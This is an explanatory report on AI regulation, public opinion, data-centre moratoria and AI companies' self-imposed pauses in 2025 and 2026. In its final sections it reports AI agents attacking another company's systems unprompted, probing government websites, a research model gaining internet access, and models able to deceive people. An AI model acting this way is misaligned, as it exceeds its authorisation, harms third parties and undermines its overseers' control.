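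New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or at least $1 billion in damage, with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, days after Trump's order, on condition that legislators amend it. The agreed version dropped the ban on release and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It closely followed California's law, though it requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

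Both laws are measured responses, since they produce evidence and leave the decision about restrictions for later. They also required little beyond what the largest companies had already promised in Seoul. This helps explain why Newsom could sign SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, without fearing that the industry would leave.

Few state officials had considered anything stronger. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) examined the reports of 18 committees that states had set up to advise them on AI, and found that the possibility of slowing or refusing AI was "largely absent". It also scored how thoroughly each report discussed the benefits and risks of AI in nine areas. Benefits scored higher overall. In health, for example, benefits received 63% of the possible points and risks 47%. No report mentioned any risk from AI in agriculture.

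The committees also worried about different things from researchers. None of the 18 reports mentioned AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, while 48% of the research documents that Migineishvili and colleagues used for comparison did. The reports were more likely than the research to discuss systems that work worse for some groups of people (50% versus 17%). The comparison is a little unfair because the research documents were chosen for listing AI's risks, while many committees had been asked how their state could profit from AI.

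Of the 35 outsiders New Jersey's committee consulted, 19 came from companies, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. The committee concluded that the state should not wait until AI was better understood, because "the learning curve is too steep to allow delay". The study cannot show that the companies changed anyone's mind, because a governor who wants economic growth may invite companies because he already agrees with them.

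### Money in politics

After the Senate vote, AI companies and investors began to spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates who want light national rules instead of state ones, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The fund's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. By February 2026, Meta had put $65 million into its own political funds, mainly for state elections.

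That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The group hoped to raise between $50 million and $75 million, while opponents of stricter rules had about $190 million, at least two and a half times as much. Anthropic's gift was the largest known on the safety side. Because it also came from an AI company, critics could accuse Anthropic of trying to shape the rules in its own favour, as they had accused OpenAI in 2023.

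Money on this scale can matter even if it changes few votes, because a legislator who sees a colleague attacked over an AI bill may decide not to write one. Nobody will be able to count how many bills are prevented this way.

### The call to ban superintelligence

While governments loosened their rules, campaigners asked for more than they had in 2023. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign.

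Unlike the six-month pause, the prohibition had no end date, and scientists might never agree that its conditions had been met. It would allow less capable AI, but nobody knows in advance which training run will produce superintelligence.

The main objection was that a ban would help China. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that it would "hand an enormous advantage to China". He pointed out that Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, had announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

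### The race as a two-country game

A simple game shows when this objection is right. Two countries each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 5. If one races alone, it gets 8 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 3. Racing also endangers everyone, so if either country races, both lose a further amount, *c*, which is the damage from losing control of the AI multiplied by the chance that it happens.

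| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 5 | 0 − *c* |
| **You race** | 8 − *c* | 3 − *c* |

When *c* is below 3, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and each gets 3 − *c*, although each could have had 5. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. People who think a pause is hopeless usually have something like it in mind.

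When *c* is above 3, a country that expects the other to hold back does better to hold back too, since 5 is more than 8 − *c*. If it expects the other to race, it should still race, because the danger is there either way and racing at least earns it 3. The situation is therefore stable if both countries hold back or if both race, and which one happens depends on whether they trust each other.

How much trust a country needs depends on *c*. Holding back is the better choice when the chance that the other country also holds back is greater than 3/*c*. A government has to be more than 75% sure that its rival will hold back if *c* is 4, more than 50% sure if *c* is 6, and more than 10% sure if *c* is 30. Inspections and chip monitoring raise each side's confidence in the other, so they can make a pause possible without changing anyone's opinion of the danger. Evidence of danger also helps, but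 only if both governments believe it.

In the game, a second racer adds nothing to the danger. If in reality two hurried projects are much more likely to end in disaster than one, a country may do better to hold back even while its rival races.

### Could self-interest lead to a moratorium?

Roussel and colleagues built a more detailed version of this game. A leading state and a trailing state each decide once whether to race or pause. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe for both, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. If the winner paused to concentrate on safety, there is no risk of catastrophe. A state is more likely to win if it races while the other pauses. The result depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much more the winner gets than the loser, how certain it is that superintelligence can be built, and how bad a catastrophe would be compared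 with the benefit of winning safely.

They find four possible situations, the first two of which also occur in the simple game. In the first, both states race because they fear losing more than they fear catastrophe. In the second, both would pause if they trusted each other. In the third, each state fears catastrophe so much that it pauses whatever the other does. In the fourth, the leader pauses because it expects to win anyway, and the state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake.

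Their formulas give thresholds for two evenly matched states in a race where the loser gets nothing. If the states are fairly certain that superintelligence can be built, a joint pause becomes stable once a catastrophe would be about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. Above about 8.9 times, each state should pause even if the other races. When the states are less certain, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state has less reason to take risks for a prize that may not exist.

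People who think superintelligence could end humanity would put the damage far above 8.9 times the benefit of winning, so on these assumptions the race looks irrational. But the assumptions favor a pause. In the model, pausing removes the danger completely, and one of the two states still goes on to build superintelligence and benefit from it. A real moratorium might reduce the danger only partly, or last so long that nobody benefits. The model also leaves out secret cheating and treats each state as one rational player, although Roussel and colleagues admit that politicians may care more about the next election.

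The weakest part of Roussel and colleagues' paper is its evidence that governments are becoming more afraid of AI. The paper mentions the pause letter, Biden's executive order, the Bletchley summit and the safety institutes that followed, all from 2023 and 2024. By the time it was published in May 2026, Trump had revoked the order, and Britain and the United States had both dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names. Two of the seven researchers also work with the Future of Life Institute, which published the call for a ban. The paper may be right that a moratorium could serve a state's interests, but most of what governments did in 2025 suggests that their leaders disagreed.

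### Does China restrain its own companies?

China already controls AI products more tightly than the United States does, so the claim that it would never hold back is at least partly wrong. Since August 2023, companies have generally had to pass a security assessment and register their model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering a chatbot to the public. Detailed official guidance on the tests includes a requirement that a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it is not supposed to answer. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until the end of August. By March 2025 the regulator had registered 346 services. Since September 2025 companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images and video.

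These rules slow companies down, and the government introduced them while China was behind. But their main purpose is political control. Chatbots must uphold "core socialist values" and refuse many questions about the Communist Party. The 2023 rules exempt research and any model a company does not offer to the Chinese public, so a laboratory can train as powerful a model as it likes.

China has also made concessions to competition. The regulator softened its first draft in 2023 after companies and academics objected, and in 2025 the legislature took a general AI law off its yearly agenda. In August 2025 the government set a target of more than 70% adoption for new AI devices and agents by 2027. A month later, a voluntary framework published under the regulator's guidance listed loss of control among the dangers of AI.

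China has therefore shown that it will accept commercial losses to prevent a danger its leaders take seriously, so far mostly uncontrolled speech. No one knows whether it would do the same to prevent an uncontrolled superintelligence, because the United States has not offered to stop if China does.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The argument from competition also affected a company that tried to limit the use of its own model. In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The department insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to accept this, and on 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared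 the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an enemy could sabotage American systems.

The Pentagon said it had no plans for either use. It argued that elected leaders and commanders should decide what the military does within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. It also feared that a company able to alter or restrict its model might do so during an operation.

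Anthropic replied that current models were not reliable enough to choose targets without a human. It also thought the law on surveillance was out of date, because the government may legally buy scattered data that AI can combine into a detailed picture of anyone's life. It was willing to keep supplying the military for other purposes, and denied that it could interfere with a model once the military was running it.

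The Pentagon's first argument is a good reason to choose another supplier, but not to label Anthropic a danger. Only the fear of interference could justify that label. The government had also threatened to use emergency powers to make Anthropic provide Claude, which is hard to reconcile with calling the company a security risk. Within hours of the announcement, OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said the agreement contained similar protections, though it had accepted the "lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic rejected.

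Hegseth had used two different laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts, with opposite results. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked one designation, and in August the court found that it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

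## What the public wants and where it has acted, 2021 to November 2026

While the US government and the EU loosened or postponed their rules, Americans grew more worried about AI. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 and found that 52% felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Only 9% were more excited than concerned.

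Semafor reports that attitudes toward AI improved for two years in surveys by Bentley University and Gallup, then worsened in 2026, when nearly four in ten adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% the year before. In a Quinnipiac University poll in March 2026, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their own day-to-day lives, 11 points more than in April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who call themselves angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

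Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that more people were using AI over the same period. Using it may have calmed some people, but Rutgers found that worry was not limited to those who avoid AI, which suggests that unfamiliarity is not the main reason people fear it.

Much of the worry is about jobs. Nearly eight in ten adults in the Bentley-Gallup survey expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a truck driver in rural Minnesota who can picture self-driving trucks on the interstate around the clock. In the poll it describes, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to protect workers, and about as many wanted it to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the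 same about competing with China, Trump's main reason for not slowing down.

### How many think AI is moving too fast

The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, conducted that poll, interviewing 2,140 adults in late September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% held that view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Roughly a quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow.

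Other pollsters got different figures. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) included "not sure" among the answers. Even with that option, which 16% chose, 63% said "too quickly" and only 19% said the pace was about right. The undecided may therefore be mostly people who would otherwise have said the pace was about right. In May, an Economist/YouGov poll found that 71% said "too fast", according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

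The lowest figure, about half, comes from a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, described in *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026). The poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act and had by then lost his race for Congress. Bores wants stricter rules, so his group had no obvious reason to prefer a low number.

Most Americans also want more regulation. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports a survey of 1,330 citizens in February and March. In it, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8% said too much. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans said "too little", as did 43% of the small group who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country.

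People agree most about disclosure. Rutgers found that about three-quarters wanted employers, companies and schools to tell people when AI was evaluating them or making decisions about them, and fewer than 6% disagreed. Strict regulation is more controversial. When Rutgers asked people to weigh the risks of AI against promoting innovation, 59% favoured strict regulation and 25% minimal regulation.

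### Slowing AI and stopping it

People who think AI is moving too fast may want to slow it or stop it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) presents the network's own poll on this, and Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) describes a Fox News poll. The Future of Life Institute (2025) published a survey in the same month that it called for a ban on superintelligence. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports a poll by Data for Progress, a left-leaning firm, about a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had just announced. The consumer group Public Citizen's digest of surveys (2026) includes an older poll by YouGov and the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute.

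| Date and sponsor | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023, Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation | Slowing AI development | 72% preferred it |
| October 2025, Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban on superintelligence | Slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI | Nearly three-quarters in favour |
| The same survey | An immediate pause until developers prove safety | Just under two-thirds in favour |
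| December 2025, Fox News | A careful approach to manage risks, or a fast one to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% fast |
| September 2026, Data for Progress | A bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | 68% for, 25% against |
| September 2026, CBS News | How far to restrain development | Slow it, but don't stop it |

One person could agree with both polls from September 2026, even though they seem to contradict each other. A temporary pause can look like a way of slowing AI down, and a ban on superintelligence would not affect most AI. Voters also had to accept or reject the pause and the ban together. Someone who only wanted AI to develop more slowly might have supported the bill because the question included no milder option.

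The Future of Life Institute's results show how loosely people hold these preferences. The shares in favour of slow development and of an immediate pause add up to well over 100%, so at least a third of respondents must have supported both. The share in favour of a pause therefore doesn't measure how many Americans would choose one over regulation.

Poll answers can change when the question mentions the drawbacks of regulation. Support for California's SB 1047 in 2024 was much lower in the poll that mentioned fines for small startups. Most voters in the Fox News poll still chose caution when the question mentioned one possible drawback, falling behind China. They might hesitate more if caution could delay medical treatments, since 57% of people in Annenberg's survey expected AI to help medical research.

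Support for slowing AI may not have grown much since 2023, even though concern has. According to Public Citizen, 66% of Americans told Ipsos in March 2026 that AI development needed to slow down. In 2023, 72% of voters preferred slowing it, but the questions and samples differed, so the lower 2026 figure isn't evidence that support fell.

### Who supports a slowdown or a ban

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a survey of 1,099 US adults from the summer of 2023. People rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as the midpoint. Average support was 4.79 for three statements about slowing AI down, and almost as high, at 4.71, for three about banning AI smarter than humans, the data centres needed to train it, and sentient AI.

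The team then estimated how support varied with fear and trust among people of similar age, income, politics and other traits. The figures are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary.

| One standard deviation more of | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk from AI | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| Trust in government on AI | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | No clear difference |
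| Trust in AI technology | −0.18 | −0.16 |

Perceived risk was by far the strongest predictor of support for slowing or banning AI. An increase of one standard deviation in perceived risk was associated with about 0.8 points more support for slowing AI on the seven-point scale, and almost a full point more for bans. People could feel at risk without expecting extinction. The average answer on whether AI was likely to cause extinction was 3.86, just below the midpoint, compared with 5.07 on whether AI might harm future generations.

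These are associations from a single survey, so they can't show that frightening people would make them support a ban. Someone who already dislikes AI may agree with every warning about it. The wording also affected the answers somewhat. People gave an average of 4.90 to a statement supporting regulation that slows AI down, but their answers to the opposite statement imply support of 4.60, probably because some people tend to agree with whatever they read.

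### Safety or innovation in seven countries

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person saw pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war, and picked the better one in each pair. The proposals put either safety or innovation first, relied on government or on companies, and applied nationally or internationally. The survey was a conjoint experiment, meaning that these features varied at random so the researchers could work out how much each one affected people's choices.

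Putting safety first made people 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal, about four times the effect of either other feature. In about half of the pairs, both proposals would have had the same aim. Where the aims differed, people must have picked the proposal that put safety ahead of innovation roughly 60% of the time, a much smaller majority than the 80% who chose caution in the Fox News poll.

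The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and modest in India. In China it was too small to distinguish from chance, although Chinese respondents were among the strongest supporters of regulating AI in general. People in five of the countries preferred international rules. People in China preferred national rules and people in the United States had no clear preference, and a worldwide pause would depend most on these two countries.

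Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that American policy, with its emphasis on innovation and companies' freedom, is a poor match for what Americans want. That conclusion is fair but limited, because the hypothetical proposals didn't require anyone to decide how many jobs or how much growth to give up for safety.

### Why worry has produced little national law

One reason is that few people vote based on AI. In the poll for Bores's group, voters ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about. Yet *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 77% of voters in a May Fox News poll called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to deal with AI regulation. These results can both be right, because it is easy to call a problem urgent without having to rank it against others. A senator has little reason to fear losing votes by ignoring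 AI, while an AI company will certainly notice a bill it dislikes.

Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but only 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on the issue, while 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent in the 2024 election, would have done better than he had in each of eight policy areas. Democrats and Republicans differed less on AI regulation than on any of the others. The political scientist Matt Levendusky, who works on the survey, thinks whichever party convinces the public that it has the right approach could benefit.

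Few leading politicians had joined Bernie Sanders's push to pause AI by August 2026, when Axios asked likely Democratic candidates for president about it (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026). Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff pointed to her bill for a moratorium on data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI, but declined to comment on halting the technology itself. Representative Ro Khanna supported a pause on data centres in three states.

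Many Americans also doubt that the government can regulate AI effectively. In Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), 67% had little or no confidence that it could, up from 62% in 2024. That share rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. The presidency changed parties in between, so people may be judging the party in power more than the government's technical ability. Even so, anyone proposing a new AI agency has to persuade voters who want regulation but doubt the government can do it well.

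Of these three explanations, distrust is probably the weakest. In Bullock and colleagues' data, trust in government made only a small difference to support for restrictions, and 59% of Pew's respondents had just as little confidence in the companies. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, a good education and managerial or professional jobs put less weight on safety than everyone else did. Legislators mostly come from that group, which may be a further explanation.

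### PauseAI and other protesters

Joep Meindertsma, a software entrepreneur, put his job on hold to found PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023. The group wants a worldwide pause in training the most powerful general AI systems and an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its proposal would allow developers to train such systems only if they could guarantee safety, which is a strong form of the precautionary principle.

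PauseAI first protested outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Its members then protested at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 and at OpenAI's headquarters in February 2024. Before the Seoul summit in May 2024, supporters held protests in 13 countries, and some in San Francisco carried signs urging OpenAI's employees to quit. Stop AI, a smaller American group that wants a permanent ban, has blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices.

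These groups kept the idea of a pause in public view, but no government or company stopped training models because of their early protests. The pause they wanted would require several governments to agree, and most people they could recruit had no influence over any of them. A resident who opposes a data centre, by contrast, can go to a council meeting, where a few local politicians may have the power to refuse it.

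### Towns pause data centres

Technology companies expected to spend more than $700 billion on American data centres in 2026, according to Levy's *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (2026). The largest data centres need a lot of land and electricity, and often water for cooling, so developers have been looking for sites in rural areas.

The number of active local groups opposing data centers more than doubled, from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 in the first months of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Chang (2026), in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, counted more than 300 local bans and moratoria since 2023, the vast majority of them from 2026. By October the total was nearly 500, according to Scripps News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). The total is less certain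 than the rise, because Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) reports that the National League of Cities had found only 76 local governments that had even attempted a moratorium, though it adds that the true number is probably higher.

It is also unclear how much construction the bans hold up. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) found that local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in three months. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that the bans themselves were holding up only 2.3 gigawatts of capacity, when the industry expected to bring 38 gigawatts online in 2027. Both could be true, because a town can ban data centres that nobody has proposed to build there, and opponents can defeat a project in court or at a permit hearing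 without a ban.

States were slower to act. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. MultiState (2026), a firm that tracks legislation, says campaigners then turned to ballot measures, in which residents vote directly on a proposal. On 14 July New York became the first state with a moratorium, when Governor Kathy Hochul stopped permits for up to a year for data centres using 50 megawatts or more. *New York, a state without nearly any data centers* (Izaguirre, 2026) suggests by its title that the state had little to lose. San Francisco was in a similar position when it banned face recognition.

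### The votes of 3 November 2026

In April, the data center industry lost a vote in Port Washington, Wisconsin, that Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (2026) treats as the first test of the issue at the ballot box. The largest test came with the midterm elections on 3 November, when 41 local measures were on the ballot in 10 states, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026).

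Voters sided against data centres in all but one of the ballot measures. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where they rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists 21 measures in Ohio alone. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five other Ohio towns banned all data centres. One Wisconsin community decided to require voters' approval for any development costing more than $450 million. Some of the votes in Illinois and New Jersey were only advisory.

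In 2026, voters had decided 47 measures by 4 November and chosen tighter control in 46, according to Ballotpedia figures in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026). Less than a week after the midterms, the council of Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5 to 0 to extend its moratorium until June 2027.

These results overstate national opposition to data centres, because people mostly organise a vote where a project has already angered them. Mahoney (2026) notes in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that citizens, not officials, started more than half of the measures, and that 77% of voters opposed development. But polls elsewhere also found opposition. In October, 71% of Ohioans polled by Bowling Green State University favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

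The results of national polls on local data centres depend on the answer options. In Annenberg's poll, which offered a neutral option, 49% of respondents opposed new data centres in their area, 21% supported them and 30% were neutral. The McDowell News' *Data center politics* (2026) cites a Gallup survey in which about 71% were opposed and barely a quarter were in favour, so very few took neither side. If the two samples were alike, roughly three in four of Annenberg's neutral respondents would have opposed a data centre if pressed to choose.

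### Electricity bills or fear of AI?

Most opponents of data centres talk about their local effects. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 77% worried that data centres would raise their electricity rates, and only 14% were willing to live near one. An organiser in northern Florida told Mahoney that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centres when he knocked on their doors. In New Mexico, where Oracle and OpenAI plan a $165 billion complex, farmers and ranchers fear for their water rights during a drought. Residents of Memphis have campaigned for years against pollution from Elon Musk's xAI site. Hochul also cited bills and natural resources, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hochul to sign one-year ban on data center construction* (2026).

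Some opponents do want to restrain AI itself. In March 2026 Sanders announced a bill to block new data centres until Congress regulated AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* (2026) reports that the bill was partly meant to slow the technology. William Lawrence, who won a Democratic nomination for Congress in Michigan helped by local anger about data centres, wanted to pause both construction and AI models. He argued that even a 5% chance of a released bioweapon or an AI hacker bringing down the economy was too great a risk.

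Brookings describes data centres as a "convenient proxy" for wider worries about lost jobs, powerful technology companies and people's lack of control. A data centre needs local permits, whereas it is hard to stop a company from releasing a model, so people who fear AI have a reason to target data centres. That doesn't show that most opponents of data centres fear AI, and the rules adopted suggest that they don't. Towns in Ohio and the state of New York set their limits in megawatts, so a data centre for storing films faces the same limit as one for training a frontier model. New York's pause is meant to last while the state writes rules for the environment and the power grid, not until AI is shown to be safe.

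A survey could separate the motives by asking people whether they would accept a data centre that paid for its own power and used little water. If most said yes, companies could win these people over without changing anything about AI. Several states are already trying to make data centres pay for their own electricity. Building trade unions also support the developers, and their members often defend the projects at council meetings. Mancur Olson's theory fits this dispute well because the neighbours and the builders both have a lot at stake in one site.

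### AI in the midterm elections

Candidates followed the change in opinion. In September 2025 a Heatmap poll had found 44% of the public in favour of building data centres and 42% against. In Ohio the Democrat Sherrod Brown called the Republican senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers", because Husted had supported tax breaks for them as lieutenant governor. Brown made the issue a central part of his campaign and won the seat, though it is impossible to say how many votes it gained him.

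Neither party had a fixed position on data centres. In Pennsylvania the Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, restricted them after his Republican opponent accused him of being too favourable to technology companies. In Texas the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, promised under pressure from a Democrat to end a state tax break worth more than $1 billion a year. Brookings cites a Washington Post analysis in which candidates of both parties became more negative about data centres in their online posts between 2024 and 2026, Republicans more so than Democrats. Trump kept defending the projects for their jobs and tax revenue, though he admitted they needed "a little public relations help".

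Candidates had much less to gain from campaigning on the risks of advanced AI. Bores, who was known for a law on frontier models, lost, but a single race against a well-funded industry campaign is weak evidence of what voters thought of that law. AI was also a minor source of information for voters. In the AP-NORC poll, 21% of adults had used it or planned to use it to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, and 10% to decide how to vote.

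## AI companies pause their own work and ask for limits, 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause if its models became too dangerous. By the end of November it had put off training its next model, OpenAI had twice halted part of its own training, and the heads of both companies wanted limits on the whole industry.

### From disclosure to binding rules

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the first of these requests in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Until then Anthropic had mostly supported disclosure laws, such as California's SB 53. Amodei wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the worst risks. He thought this had changed with Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had declined to release publicly because it was so good at finding flaws in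 software.

Amodei proposed measured but demanding rules, under which the government would treat frontier models much as it treats aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He added that AI might soon need stricter rules, closer to those for nuclear materials, but he did not want to ask for them yet.

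On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) lists Amodei among the signatories, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and Google's head of AI safety. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development, or recursive self-improvement, means AI doing the research that produces better AI.

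The letter's signatories wanted governments to be able to slow AI later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, which did not require them to give up anything.

### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI's first pause followed an incident that became public in July. A group of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, without being asked to. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, 2026). Other training continued, and Heath reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that the company moved resources to safety. The conditions for resuming the paused training are unclear.

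By 11 September, Sam Altman had told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). On 12 September, Amodei argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been improving much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face incident but more capable could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

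He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments would seek coordination with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have used the time well. He compared studying the models of that period to learn about dangerous AI with experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Models could now deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers had something to study, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Nick Bostrom had made a similar argument for pausing late. This argument is a reasonable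 answer to the charge of inconsistency, but the 2023 letter had also asked for time to write rules, and by 2026 the United States still had no binding federal rules for frontier models.

According to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Altman agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the general direction. Jensen Huang disagreed. He heads Nvidia, which sells the chips the others use for training.

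OpenAI then halted more of its work. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited internet access. The public learned of the pause around 26 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). When training restarted, it ran without live internet access. OpenAI also has a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

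During the pause OpenAI also postponed the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the new version was more persistent at completing tasks, and that the company's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for avoiding unauthorised behaviour. The next day, 29 September, the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

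### The statements of 30 November

On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, Anthropic and OpenAI both published new proposals. Amodei outlined a five-part law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, notes that the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

| Part of the law | What it would require |
|---|---|
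| Risk assessments | An assessment each time a frontier model starts training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents |
| Testing and audits | Tests by the government or licensed third parties, with power to block both release and internal training |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders working inside each company, as bank supervisors do |
| Speed limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help improve the next one |
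| Pacing | Capability thresholds that stop training or release when safety and security have not kept up |

The plan goes well beyond Amodei's June essay, which proposed that the government test models before release. By November he wanted the government to be able to stop a company from training a model even if it would never be released. This makes sense if the main danger now comes from unreleased models, which can escape the laboratory or speed up work on their successors. He still called a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believed companies could build it safely.

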